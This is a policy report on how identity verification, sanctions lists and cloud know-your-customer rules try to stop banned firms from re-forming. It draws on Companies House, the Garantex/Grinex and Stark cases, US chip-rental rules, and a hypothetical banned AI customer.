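The identity check establishes that a director exists and is the person holding the passport, but not that the director makes the company's decisions. A nominee fronting a company that somebody else controls therefore passes as easily as an honest director. Tax Policy Associates' *How criminals use “muppets” to commit corporate fraud* (2025) describes "muppet" directors of this kind, who are real people, often recruited through Facebook.

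In March 2026 Companies House discovered that somebody had used social media to target people in a community in Northern Ireland, paid them for their personal details and used these to set up fraudulent companies. The annual report does not give the companies' formation dates, so some may have been formed before the check became compulsory. But the method is easy to adapt to the new rules, because a recruiter who used to buy only a name and address can pay the person a little more to complete the check too.

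British law requires companies to report who controls them. Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) explains that a person with significant control may hold more than 25% of the shares or votes, have the power to appoint or remove directors, or influence key decisions without formally owning anything. The last category includes someone who controls a company through a stand-in director. A UK government (2026) letter to a parliamentary committee adds that if a trustee controls a company and a beneficiary of the trust has significant influence over the trust's activities, the company must report the beneficiary as well.

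The weakness is that Companies House relies on the company to name the people it verifies. If the company names a stand-in as its controller and leaves out the man who gives the orders, Companies House will verify the stand-in and nobody will ask the real controller for his passport. Omitting him is an offence, but Companies House first has to learn that he exists, and checking the people who were named won't reveal him.

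Tarn Software, the successor to the banned Marlow Data, would have little trouble registering in Britain. Its new director has a genuine passport and no record. Its five equal owners again each fall below the 25% threshold, and unless one dominates the others or they have agreed to act together, Tarn may not have to name any of them. The register would then show a compliant company with one verified director and none of the people the developer had banned.

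The code does make muppets easier to trace. Investigators who find a fraudulent company can now question a real person, who may be able to identify the recruiter. People who understand that risk should want more money for their names, which makes it more expensive for a banned actor to return. The people in Northern Ireland may not have understood the risk, and a recruiter can look for somebody poorer or less well informed.

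A single muppet can also serve many companies. Unlike the personhood credentials discussed earlier, a personal code does not ration anything, because British law does not limit how many companies one person can direct. The code does let Companies House see when one person suddenly joins fifty boards, which is worth investigating. Spreading the companies among fifty muppets avoids that pattern but may create others. After the Northern Ireland case, Companies House flagged every application from the area for extra checks, including those from honest applicants. It says this shut down the immediate risk.

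### Agents who vouch for others

Authorised service providers had verified 783,000 people by the end of March 2026, about a fifth of the total. For those people, Companies House relies on checks by a private firm that the customer pays. Geary's employer, Law Debenture, is one of these firms and offers the service in more than 120 countries, with no need to visit Britain. This helps honest directors abroad whose documents the government app rejects. It also means that the firm may be the only party in Britain that has checked the director's documents.

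Agents have reasons to be careful. They must be based in Britain and supervised there under money laundering rules. ACCA's *Companies House identity verification*, from another accountants' body, warns that agents take on full legal responsibility for the accuracy of their checks and can lose their authorisation or face prosecution. By March 2026 Companies House had suspended 74 agents and removed 56. Those totals do not separate agents who had approved false identities from those who had only fallen behind on paperwork. Companies House nevertheless lists complicit agents and front directors among the common forms of abuse.

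The experiments in which researchers posed as customers showed how many firms would form a company without asking for identification. Authorisation should exclude the most careless firms from verifying people, but a respectable firm can also make mistakes. In July 2025 Tax Policy Associates described a man who had registered a series of fake banks at Companies House under the names of real ones. A legitimate formation agent had helped him, and whenever he was caught, he did it again. An identity check would confirm who he was, but to stop him, somebody would also have to look up his history and refuse the next application.

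Unauthorised agents can do damage on a larger scale. The High Court closed three linked firms that had helped register more than 11,000 British companies, mostly for clients in China, without any money laundering checks. Many had no real presence in Britain, and post piled up at an address that many shared. Such a firm can no longer vouch for its clients' identities, but it may still be able to file their papers. People who file on behalf of companies will not have to verify their own identities before the end of 2027, according to the accountancy firm PKF Francis Clark (2026).

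Spotlight on Corruption lists further gaps that, as of June 2026, the government had set no date to close. They include limited partnerships, companies that act as directors of other companies, and the officers of companies that control other companies. A banned actor could put one of these between himself and the company he uses.

### The March 2026 defect

The reliability of a verified record also depends on the security of the system that stores it. On 12 March 2026, John Hewitt of the firm Ghost Mail found that any logged-in user of the Companies House filing service could open another company's private account. Neidle (2026) reported in *Companies House flaw exposed five million directors and enabled company hijacking* that the defect had existed for five months. According to SecurityWeek's *UK Companies House Exposed Details of Millions of Firms*, an intruder could have seen directors'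 home addresses, email addresses and dates of birth, and changed the company's details.

Companies House fixed the defect, reported it to the data protection regulator, and concluded after an investigation that the overall impact was very low. The regulator has closed the case. The defect was in the filing service, not the identity check, so it did not let anyone pass the check with a false passport.

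But it shows another way back for a banned actor, who could take over an honest company instead of forming a new one. The hijacked company would have years of accounts, a verified director and no connection to the ban. The exposed data could also help with impersonation. A director verified by an agent saves the code to an online account by entering it with a date of birth. Anyone who knows the date of birth needs only the code and access to the director's email to do the same.

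### Australia's director numbers

Australia adopted a similar system earlier, aimed specifically at phoenix companies. The researchers who had tried to count illegal phoenix activity there also made 25 recommendations for reducing it, including a permanent identification number for each director. Their leader, Helen Anderson, told the University of Melbourne (2017) that it was harder to get a driving licence than to become a director, because nobody checked a director's identity. She said directors could hide a string of failures by giving a false name or date of birth, which prevented regulators from linking the failures to the same person.

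Australia introduced director identification numbers in November 2021 and gave existing directors until the end of November 2022 to apply. As in Britain, a director must prove their identity once and then keeps the same number at every company. Counting the directors who have a number would show compliance, but not whether fewer directors were abandoning their debts. Even with good figures on phoenix activity, it would be hard to attribute a fall to the numbers, because the new offences of 2020 came into force shortly before them.

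Anderson expected the numbers to deter casual offenders, who thought they were invisible, but not to eliminate complex schemes. That is plausible, because a director number is most useful against somebody who returns under their own name. Many phoenix directors do, since starting another company after a failure is usually legal. The number makes their earlier failures easy to find, but it does not stop them from starting another company.

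For that reason, the researchers also proposed a public list of "restricted" directors, covering anyone involved in five or more business failures within five years, and closer scrutiny of the people on it. They wanted free public access to the register too, so that a supplier could look up a director before giving the company credit. A director who expects to end up on the list can still ask a spouse to apply for a number and be the next company's director on paper.

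### The United States narrows its rule

The United States asked companies about their owners without first building a verified register of directors. States had let people form companies by naming only a contact, often the lawyer or agent who filed the papers. Transparency International U.S.'s *Exposing the Fraudsters* (2025) points out that even the agent did not have to know who the true owners were. Investigators tracing money from a fraud could therefore reach a company and be unable to find out who owned it.

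Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to change this. It required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, giving each owner's date of birth, address and an image of an identity document. Companies had to report anyone who owned at least 25% or exercised substantial control, and, as under FinCEN's rule for banks, they could not name a nominee in place of the real owner. But as in Britain, the information came from the company, and an image of a passport is weaker proof of identity than a live face check.

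Reporting began in January 2024, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state still had to report, and they no longer had to report owners who were US persons. The exemption covers the shell companies from Delaware, Nevada and Wyoming that the researchers posing as customers had found especially easy to get.

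The original rule would have done little to help AI developers directly, because FinCEN's database was never open to the public. Government agencies could use it, and banks could have used it with a customer's consent. Under the exemption, domestic companies do not have to report their owners to it. When a new Delaware company applies for an account, the developer has to ask who controls it and has no federal register to check the answer against.

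## Case histories of sanctioned firms that re-formed

Governments cannot make a sanctioned foreign firm undergo an identity check, so they publish its name and leave banks, suppliers and other companies to recognise it. Some sanctioned firms have continued operating under new names, and officials and private investigators have documented a few of these cases almost day by day.

### From one name to a family of companies

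An entry on OFAC's list gives the target's legal name and any other identifying details OFAC has, such as aliases, addresses, registration numbers and, for a cryptocurrency business, wallet addresses. Banks and suppliers use software to check their customers against the list. A new company with a new name and registration number produces no match, and neither does an old subsidiary that OFAC has not listed.

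OFAC's 50 percent rule covers part of this gap by extending a block to any company at least half owned by blocked persons. The rule includes indirect ownership, according to the US Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*. For example, if OFAC blocks Orlov, who owns 50% of Birch Holdings, which owns 50% of Cedar Servers, then both companies are blocked. Orlov's indirect share of Cedar is only 25%, but OFAC applies the rule one company at a time. Birch is blocked because Orlov owns half of it, and Cedar is then blocked because Birch owns half of it.

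| Orlov's stake in Birch | Birch's stake in Cedar | Orlov's share of Cedar | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | Blocked | Blocked |
| 49% | 50% | 24.5% | Not automatically blocked | Not automatically blocked |
| 100% | 49% | 49% | Blocked | Not automatically blocked |

Orlov can free both companies from sanctions by selling 1% of Birch. The same sale takes his share of Cedar below 25%, the level at which FinCEN's rule would require Cedar's bank to ask for his name as an owner. The sale has to be genuine, and any property that US persons had already frozen stays frozen until OFAC releases it. But a supplier who looks Birch up in a register sees only that Orlov owns 49%, not whether the sale was genuine or whether any property is still frozen.

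The rule is also based on ownership, not control, so Orlov could sell his 1% and go on running Birch. To stop that, OFAC has to list Birch by name, which it can do on grounds of control alone. The US Treasury Department's *Treasury Designates Russian Companies Supporting Sanctions Evasion Through Virtual Asset Services* (2024) announced sanctions on thirteen entities, including five that were sanctioned because listed persons owned or controlled them.

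The rule is harder to avoid because it adds up the stakes of all blocked owners. Three of the men Treasury listed with Aeza Group, a Russian web-hosting company, each owned 33% of it, so their combined 99% would have blocked the company even if Treasury had not listed it. But if each of them took 16% of a new company, their combined 48% would not block it. A supplier that misjudges such a case can still be fined, because OFAC can impose civil penalties without showing that the supplier knew who the owners were.

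### The Entity List and the Affiliates Rule

The Commerce Department keeps a separate list with a narrower effect. Anyone who wants to send American goods or technology, such as advanced chips, to a foreign company on the Entity List needs a licence from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The company keeps its property and can go on trading in everything else. (Whether a listed company may rent time on chips in somebody else's data centre is a separate question.)

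For most of the list's history, its restrictions did not depend on ownership. Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) describes the "legally distinct" standard, under which the restrictions cover a listed company and any part of it without a separate legal existence, such as a branch, but not separately incorporated subsidiaries, even wholly owned ones. A listed firm could therefore order through an existing subsidiary instead of re-forming, as long as the exporter did not know that the goods would go on to the parent. To restrict subsidiaries, Commerce had to list them individually, and it was often slow to do so. It listed Inspur Group, a Chinese server maker, in March 2023 and six of its subsidiaries in March 2025.

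In September 2025 the Commerce Department adopted an ownership test modelled on OFAC's, much as Anthropic had done for its own customers. Under this Affiliates Rule, any entity at least 50% owned by listed entities automatically came under the same restrictions (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). According to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*, an exporter who knew that a listed firm owned part of a customer, but could not find out how much, had to get a licence. By contrast, OFAC's 50 percent rule gives a customer with opaque ownership the benefit of the doubt as long as nobody can show who owns it.

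The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks, too short a time to find out whether it would have made much difference. The National Law Review's *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) traces its suspension on 10 November 2025 to a trade deal that followed a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in South Korea. The suspension was due to end a year later, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it until 10 January 2027. As a result, in December 2026 an unlisted subsidiary of a listed Chinese firm is again outside the list.

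Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule* notes that Commerce's restrictions still apply to listed addresses as well as listed entities. A new company that moves to a listed address is therefore subject to the licence requirement whoever owns it, and so is an unrelated business at the same address.

### Garantex and Grinex

Garantex was a cryptocurrency exchange that let customers swap rubles for digital currency. Its founders registered it in Estonia in 2019 and ran it from Moscow. OFAC sanctioned it on 5 April 2022 for handling money from ransomware gangs and online drug markets.

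Garantex kept its name for almost three years after it was sanctioned. According to the US Justice Department's *Garantex Cryptocurrency Exchange Disrupted in International Operation*, Garantex's administrators moved its working wallets to new addresses every day so that American exchanges would not recognise them. Each new wallet served the same purpose as a new login, and American firms that screened against known addresses kept dealing with Garantex without realising it.

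On 6 March 2025, American, German and Finnish authorities seized Garantex's web domains and servers. By then its successor, Grinex, was ready. TRM Labs' *Grinex Emerges as Likely Garantex Rebrand* uses Kyrgyz company records to describe the preparations. Crystal Intelligence, another firm that traces cryptocurrency, found the earliest technical signs of the new site.

| Date | Event | Days before or after the seizure |
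|---|---|---|
| 5 April 2022 | OFAC lists Garantex | 1,066 before |
| 13 December 2024 | Old Vector, which will issue a new token called A7A5, registers in Kyrgyzstan | 83 before |
| 18 December 2024 | Somebody sets up Grinex's email | 78 before |
| 23 December 2024 | Grinex registers in Kyrgyzstan | 73 before |
| 6 March 2025 | Authorities seize Garantex's domains and servers | 0 |
| 10 March 2025 | Grinex's website goes live | 4 after |
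| 14 August 2025 | OFAC lists Grinex | 161 after |
| 15 April 2026 | Grinex loses $13.74 million in a theft and then suspends operations | 405 after |

Grinex kept almost everything that mattered to Garantex's customers. It had nearly the same interface, took on Garantex's clients and said it was considering hiring former staff. Customers whose money had been frozen received the same amount in A7A5, a ruble-pegged token. But TRM Labs' *Garantex, Grinex, and the A7A5 Token* reports that the person who incorporated Grinex had no known history in the exchange business. If that person was also the owner on record, a bank applying the 50 percent rule would have found no reason to block Grinex.

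Public information was enough to connect Grinex to Garantex. Telegram channels linked to Garantex advertised Grinex within days, and Grinex announced an agreement to take over Garantex's clients. The blockchain, a public record of transactions, also showed Garantex moving funds into A7A5 from January 2025, two months before the seizure.

US authorities froze more than $26 million. Global Ledger's *Same Garantex, Different Sauce. “New” Russian Exchange Grinex Launched* puts Garantex's 2024 turnover at over $14.5 billion, so the frozen sum was less than an average day's trade of about $40 million. The loss still mattered, because an exchange keeps only a small fee on the money it handles. Garantex also lost customers to two rivals, Rapira and ABCEX, whose volumes rose in the month of the seizure. Its technical administrator, Aleksej Besciokov, was arrested in India and died in custody that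 August, and the US government offered $5 million for information leading to the arrest of a co-founder.

When OFAC listed Grinex, it also listed three executives and six associated companies. By then Grinex had handled billions of dollars, officials told The Record (*US updates sanctions on Russian cryptocurrency exchange Garantex*). ICIJ's *Cryptocurrency exchange Garantex lives on despite sanctions, new report unveils* (2025) reports that the Russian branch of Transparency International identified two more successors, the payment platform Exved and MKAN Coin, an exchange that works through Telegram. The investigators posed as an electronics exporter and signed up with Exved in 30 minutes. A payment agent working with Exved gave them a wallet address that had received money from a Garantex wallet already under sanctions. They later linked MKAN Coin to Garantex after finding a large set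 of leaked documents.

Grinex blamed the April 2026 theft on Western intelligence agencies. The tracing firm Chainalysis suggested that insiders might have staged it, according to The Hacker News' *$13.74M Hack Shuts Down Sanctioned Grinex* (2026). TokenSpot, another Kyrgyz exchange that TRM Labs considers a likely front for Grinex, lost less than $5,000 to the same attacker and had fully reopened by the next day. That autumn, the United States extended its sanctions on the network to A7, the payment business behind the token, according to EUalive's *U.S. sanctions Russia-linked payment network tied to Moldovan oligarch Ilan Shor* (2026).

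### Stark Industries and Aeza

Web hosts rent out servers and internet addresses. "Bulletproof" hosts attract criminals by ignoring complaints and legal demands. Stark Industries Solutions, a host registered in Britain, appeared two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and became a major source of cyberattacks on European targets. The EU imposed sanctions on it on 20 May 2025.

Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* dates the transfer of Stark's Russian infrastructure to another company, UFO Hosting, to as early as 10 April, 40 days before the listing. GreyNoise's *Stark Industries Shell Game* attributes the early move to a leak. Moldovan and EU media had reported on 8 May that the Neculiti brothers, who were behind Stark, would be on the next sanctions list. But the first transfer came four weeks before those reports, so the brothers either had an earlier warning or had another reason to move.

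After the listing, the business took the name THE.Hosting, under a Dutch company called WorkTitans. Its new network number, which identifies a network to the rest of the internet, dates from 24 June, 35 days after the listing. The equipment was mostly the same, and Recorded Future (2025) could still attribute most of it to Stark. Much of Stark's address space went to a new Moldovan company, PQ Hosting Plus. KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) links this company to the brothers' original firm, PQ Hosting, through a phone number that both used.

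The EU also did not list the Dutch host MIRhosting when it sanctioned Stark, although KrebsOnSecurity, a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, had identified MIRhosting as central to Stark's network a year earlier. In May 2026 the Dutch authorities arrested the co-owners of MIRhosting and WorkTitans (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). daily.dev's *Netherlands Seizes 800 Servers, Arrests 2 for Aiding Cyberattacks* dates the arrests to 18 May, 363 days after the listing, and reports that the men are accused of breaking EU sanctions law by supplying Stark. Between the listing and the arrests, pro-Russian attackers used the two companies' networks more than any others to attack Danish government bodies.

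Aeza re-formed only after it was sanctioned. The US Treasury Department sanctioned it on 1 July 2025, along with four of its leaders, two Russian subsidiaries and a British company. Aeza then created a second British company, Hypercore, and rebranded to hide the connection, according to Cyberwarzone's *Sanctions Hit Russia’s Bulletproof Hosting Provider*. Treasury says Aeza used Hypercore to move its network infrastructure. The United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore as a front for Aeza on 19 November, 141 days after the first sanctions (Baker McKenzie, *US, UK and Australia Jointly Sanction Russian Cybercrime Service Providers*).

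Nobody has published what the change cost Aeza, but a British company was cheap and easy to form. Companies House did not start verifying new directors' identities until 18 November, one day before Hypercore was sanctioned. Even if the check had started earlier, a nominee director could have passed it.

### Customers to keep and equipment to move

Garantex and Stark were hard to hide after they re-formed because Garantex, an exchange, needed its old customers and Stark, a host, needed large blocks of internet addresses. An exchange has to tell its old customers where it has gone, and investigators can read the same Telegram channels. Anyone can look up which company holds a block of addresses.

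A banned user of an AI model reveals less about its identity than a re-formed sanctioned firm does, because it buys a service instead of selling one. Tarn Software has to let Marlow Data's old clients know that it is the same team, but it has no reason to tell the AI developer. It can replace its laptops cheaply, though it can't easily change the work it wants the model to do. The sanctions cases may therefore make banned actors look easier to recognise than they would be to an AI developer.

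Like some of the bus companies, Garantex and Stark prepared their next identities before the authorities acted. An investigator can look for such successors by tracing where a firm's money and equipment went in the months before the ban.

### The firms that leave no story

Case histories cannot show how often sanctioned firms re-form, because they cover only the firms that get caught. Suppose a government sanctions 100 firms and catches 20 re-forming. Of the other 80, perhaps 70 gave up and ten re-formed unnoticed, or perhaps ten gave up and 70 re-formed unnoticed. Sanctions would have worked far better in the first case, but both would produce the same 20 case histories.

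The times to discovery have a similar bias, because they include only successors that somebody caught. OFAC listed Grinex 157 days after its website went live, and Dutch investigators moved against WorkTitans 328 days after its new network appeared. A successor still hidden after five years has no discovery date, so the true average must be longer, by an unknown amount.

Garantex was also far from typical. TRM Labs estimates that it accounted for 70% of all cryptocurrency volume linked to sanctioned entities after it was sanctioned in 2022. If that is right, many of the other sanctioned entities must have been small or inactive, though some may have hidden their activity well. A firm as large as Garantex also attracts investigators, who might never look at a small trading company that had changed its name.

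Most of the detail comes from companies such as TRM Labs, Crystal Intelligence and Recorded Future, which sell tools for finding hidden connections and benefit when evasion looks common. That is a reason to be careful with their general claims, such as TRM's remark that well-resourced sanctioned entities often re-emerge. Their specific findings are more reliable because others can check a registration date or a blockchain transfer. Official action later confirmed the main finding in the Garantex case.

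A researcher could estimate how often sanctioned firms re-form by starting from sanctions lists rather than known scandals. In October 2026 the EU added almost 1,600 people and entities at once, according to EEAS's *EU adopts its largest-ever package of sanctions listings* (2026). The researcher could draw 200 of the companies at random and follow their owners, staff, addresses and shipments for two years. Following 200 similar companies that the EU had not listed would help, because some firms close and reopen under new names for ordinary reasons. The study would still miss the best-hidden successors, but it would count the firms that gave up instead of re-forming.

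### Delay and cost as success

Defenders of sanctions can reply that nobody expected a listing to make a firm disappear, and that sanctions succeed if they make its business slower, riskier and more expensive. On the day Britain announced its listing of Hypercore, the National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* (2025) quoted a senior officer who predicted that sanctions on such hosts would inhibit criminals' ability to plan and profit from their schemes.

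The cases offer some evidence for it. Garantex had to keep changing its wallets, and later lost money, servers, staff and customers. Stark had to split its network among companies in at least three countries. But listing Garantex achieved much less than the seizure. The exchange kept its name and most of its business for 1,066 days after the listing. It lost its servers and $26 million when police acted with help from Tether, which issues the digital dollars Garantex was holding and can freeze them remotely.

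It is also unclear how much the losses reduced crime. Many of Garantex's customers moved to Rapira, which was still growing in April 2025 and later did more than $72 million of direct business with Grinex. Garantex's owners lost that custom, but a ransomware gang that had to switch exchanges may only have been inconvenienced. The owners also had a lot to gain by returning. At an illustrative fee of 0.1%, Grinex would have earned $1 million on every billion dollars it handled, while a shell company costs a few thousand dollars at most. Treasury says the ultimate goal of sanctions is to change behaviour, and they have achieved little of that in any of these cases.

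The best argument for listing these firms is that it later let prosecutors bring charges without having to prove that the accused carried out a cyberattack. Besciokov was charged with conspiring to violate sanctions, and the two Dutch hosts face charges because the EU had made it illegal to supply Stark. The threat of such charges should also make it harder for a listed firm to find partners, though it did not deter these men. An AI developer's own ban carries no comparable threat. A reseller that knowingly serves a banned user may lose its account, but it is unlikely to be prosecuted unless the user is also under sanctions or the reseller has broken some other law.

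## Know-your-customer rules for cloud computing

A company on the Entity List needs a licence to buy advanced American chips, but for most of the list's history it could rent the same chips through the cloud. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out chips by the hour, often to companies that could not afford a large data centre. When Egan and Heim proposed identity checks for these customers in 2023, American providers did not have to verify a customer's identity before giving it access to advanced chips.

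### What a cloud provider can see

A provider knows who pays the bill, what the contract covers, which chips the customer uses and for how many hours, and how those chips are connected. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), this is probably enough to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and to estimate how much computing the work has taken. The provider would need access to the customer's code and data to tell which data the customer trains on or whether the customer has run a particular safety test. Some providers also sell "confidential" computing, which prevents even the provider from looking at the data.

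The provider usually doesn't see its customer's customers either. If a firm in Singapore rents 1,000 chips and sublets them to twenty other firms, the provider sees one account and one payer. It might infer from the pattern of use that several firms are sharing the chips, but it can't learn their names that way.

Heim and colleagues argue that governments should still use cloud providers as intermediaries, much as they require airlines to keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding. They propose four jobs for providers: protecting AI systems from theft, keeping records of who used how much computing power, verifying what customers say about themselves and their work, and cutting off customers who break the rules.

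A cloud provider can end a customer's access at any moment, whereas an exporter cannot recall a chip it has shipped to China. This is a strong argument for regulating chip rentals instead of forbidding them.

### The 2021 order and the 2024 proposal

The US government's first attempt at cloud identity checks was a response to re-entry. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The order described foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them and moved to new ones before investigators could trace them. According to the order, foreign resellers made this easier.

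President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 extended know-your-customer policy for cloud computing to AI. According to Heim and colleagues, it called for cloud providers to run an identification programme for foreign customers and to tell the government when those customers trained highly capable models.

The Commerce Department published its proposed rule in January 2024, three years after the first order. The rule would have required providers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, contact details, source of payment and IP addresses, identify any beneficial owners, and verify the customer's identity. Providers would also have had to make sure their foreign resellers did the same, certify their identity-check programmes to the department every year, and report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department could also have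 ordered providers to restrict accounts held by particular people or in particular countries.

Trade groups for cloud and internet companies objected that the checks would be expensive and intrusive, and would send foreign customers to competitors abroad. The rule would also have affected Americans, because providers would have had to ask every customer to find out which ones were foreign.

The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order. The revocation removed the basis for the AI reporting duty but left Trump's own 2021 order on identity checks in place. In June 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).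 The bill would add little if providers already had to report, so the reporting duty does not seem to have taken effect.

### A threshold for very large customers

Egan and Heim would check far fewer customers, but more thoroughly. Their scheme covers only customers, American as well as foreign, who use enough computing power to train a frontier model. They suggest starting at roughly the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million.

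A provider can tell from its bills, without looking at any code or data, when a customer is approaching such a threshold. An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a customer running 10,000 of them for 90 days could perform at most about 8 × 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4's training took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵. Chips rarely work at full speed, but even at 40% of full speed this customer would pass the threshold.

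Before that point, the provider would have to obtain proof of incorporation, the names of directors and senior managers, and the names, birth dates, home addresses and identity document numbers of all beneficial owners. It would check this information against government registers and sanctions lists. It would also ask what the computing power was for, watch for use that didn't match the stated purpose, and report high-risk customers to the government. Possible warning signs include unclear funding sources and large data transfers to or from a country of concern.

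This kind of vetting is practical because the customers are few and each one pays a lot. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, 10,000 chips for 90 days cost about $43 million, so spending $20,000 on lawyers and investigators would add about 0.05% to the bill. The same investigation of a chatbot subscriber who pays $20 a month, and who needs only a working payment card to sign up, would use up 83 years of fees. A large customer also negotiates a contract and has usually given its ownership papers to a bank already. If it is a new company, it must explain where it got the money.

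The scheme would not have affected Marlow Data or its successor, Tarn Software, whose six people would never need that much computing power. Egan and Heim accept that some dangerous models need little computing power and would leave those to other safeguards. Their proposal covers only developing models. Heim and colleagues likewise leave out services that sell access to ready-made models, the kind of access Tarn wants from an AI developer.

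A threshold also needs regular adjustment. Egan and Heim expected the computing power used for frontier training to keep doubling every six to twelve months. At that rate, frontier training would use 8 to 64 times as much computing power after three years, and a threshold left at its original level would cover many ordinary companies. But raising the threshold could exempt models it used to cover, because better algorithms let developers build the same model with less computing power. Egan and Heim therefore recommend that the government and industry review the threshold regularly, taking into account how well society can cope with the risks.

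### Splitting the work

After the United States required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers stayed below the threshold by dividing their money among several accounts or days. Congress later made this practice, called structuring, a crime.

A cloud customer could do the same. If the customer in the earlier example bought a fifth of its 8 × 10²⁵ operations from each of five providers, each would see at most 1.6 × 10²⁵, below the threshold. Splitting the training would be less convenient, because the chips training a single model constantly exchange results and work best close together. Running a finished model is much easier to split, since each user's request can go to a different data centre.

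Egan and Heim would make each provider responsible for noticing when one customer poses as several. To catch a customer who uses several providers, the providers would need to share information about their customers, which antitrust law may restrict because they are competitors. Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on what providers may share. A government office could add up a customer's purchases across providers, but only if providers also reported customers below the threshold, and the scheme would then no longer be limited to a few large firms.

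A reseller may buy enough computing power to exceed the threshold and satisfy every check on its own directors and owners, then divide that power among customers the provider has never heard of. Egan and Heim suggest that providers investigate these customers "where relevant", which doesn't specify how far down the chain of customers a provider must look.

### Renting restricted chips abroad

Chinese companies could generally rent American chips legally, so they did not need false names or hidden owners to do it. The law firm Wiley explains why in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. In 2009 BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that licenses exports, advised that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014. Because the chips stayed where they were, the provider had not exported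 anything to the customer.

Several companies took advantage of this. In 2023 the Financial Times reported that iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company on the Entity List, was renting access to Nvidia's A100 chips. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, an unlisted company in Shanghai, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. The seller of the servers was an American company about one-third owned by Inspur, the Chinese server maker on the Entity List. The suspended Affiliates Rule would have applied only at 50% ownership or more, and the newspaper reported no breach of the law.

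Megaspeed International, a company based in Singapore, supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). This was generally permitted if the chips had reached those data centres lawfully. Investigators also suspect Megaspeed of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China itself, which would be unlawful without a licence.

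These cases are weak evidence about re-entry, because a company that can rent openly has no reason to use a false identity.

### The November 2026 rule

Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a company to get a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to certain foreign firms. These are firms with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A data centre that starts serving such firms after receiving the chips also needs a licence. One that was already serving them has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or it may face restrictions on future exports. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use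 to recommend products and posts.

Chip exporters and data centres must investigate their customers, including whether anyone from the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls them. This is a form of KYC, although its purpose is to decide who needs a licence. A Malaysian company with a Chinese parent counts as Chinese however many subsidiaries lie between them. If the parent hides behind a nominee, the data centre has to discover the connection itself. Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a data centre cannot protect itself by ignoring obvious signs.

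Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance". An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips would total about seven times that. The threshold measures how fast the chips can work, so a customer could use 700 H100s for years without passing it. Egan and Heim's threshold instead counts all the work a customer has done.

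The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of data centres that share work over a network. This makes it harder for an operator to avoid the rule by spreading one customer's chips over several buildings. But a Chinese firm could rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected data centres, 3,500 in all, without its rentals putting any of them over the limit.

The table shows how the law treats different arrangements by a Chinese company that has no licence and uses more chips than the limit.

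| Arrangement | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Importing advanced chips into China | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Buying advanced chips for a subsidiary in Malaysia | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Renting them from an independent data centre in Malaysia | Generally permitted | The data centre or its supplier needs a licence |
| Renting them from a data centre in the United States | Generally permitted | Apparently still permitted, because nobody exports the chips |

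Lawyers may still dispute whether the third arrangement was legal before November. In the new rule, BIS makes claims about the legality of earlier data centre deals that Morrison Foerster calls contestable. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, so its details may change.

BIS now also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion unusually high. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. In these five countries, a smaller foreign data centre therefore faces government scrutiny before it receives these chips, even if it has no Chinese customers.

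### The Remote Access Security Act

The rule controls where chips go. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would let the Commerce Department control the renting of chips as well. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Secretary of Commerce decides that this use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. That would cover a Chinese company using chips in Virginia. Baker McKenzie describes the bill as an amendment to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind American controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

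The bill would give the department a power but wouldn't require the department to use it. The department would only have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned regulations. The bill also doesn't require cloud providers to identify their customers, but in practice they would have to, because a provider can't apply for a licence to serve a Chinese firm unless it knows the firm is Chinese.

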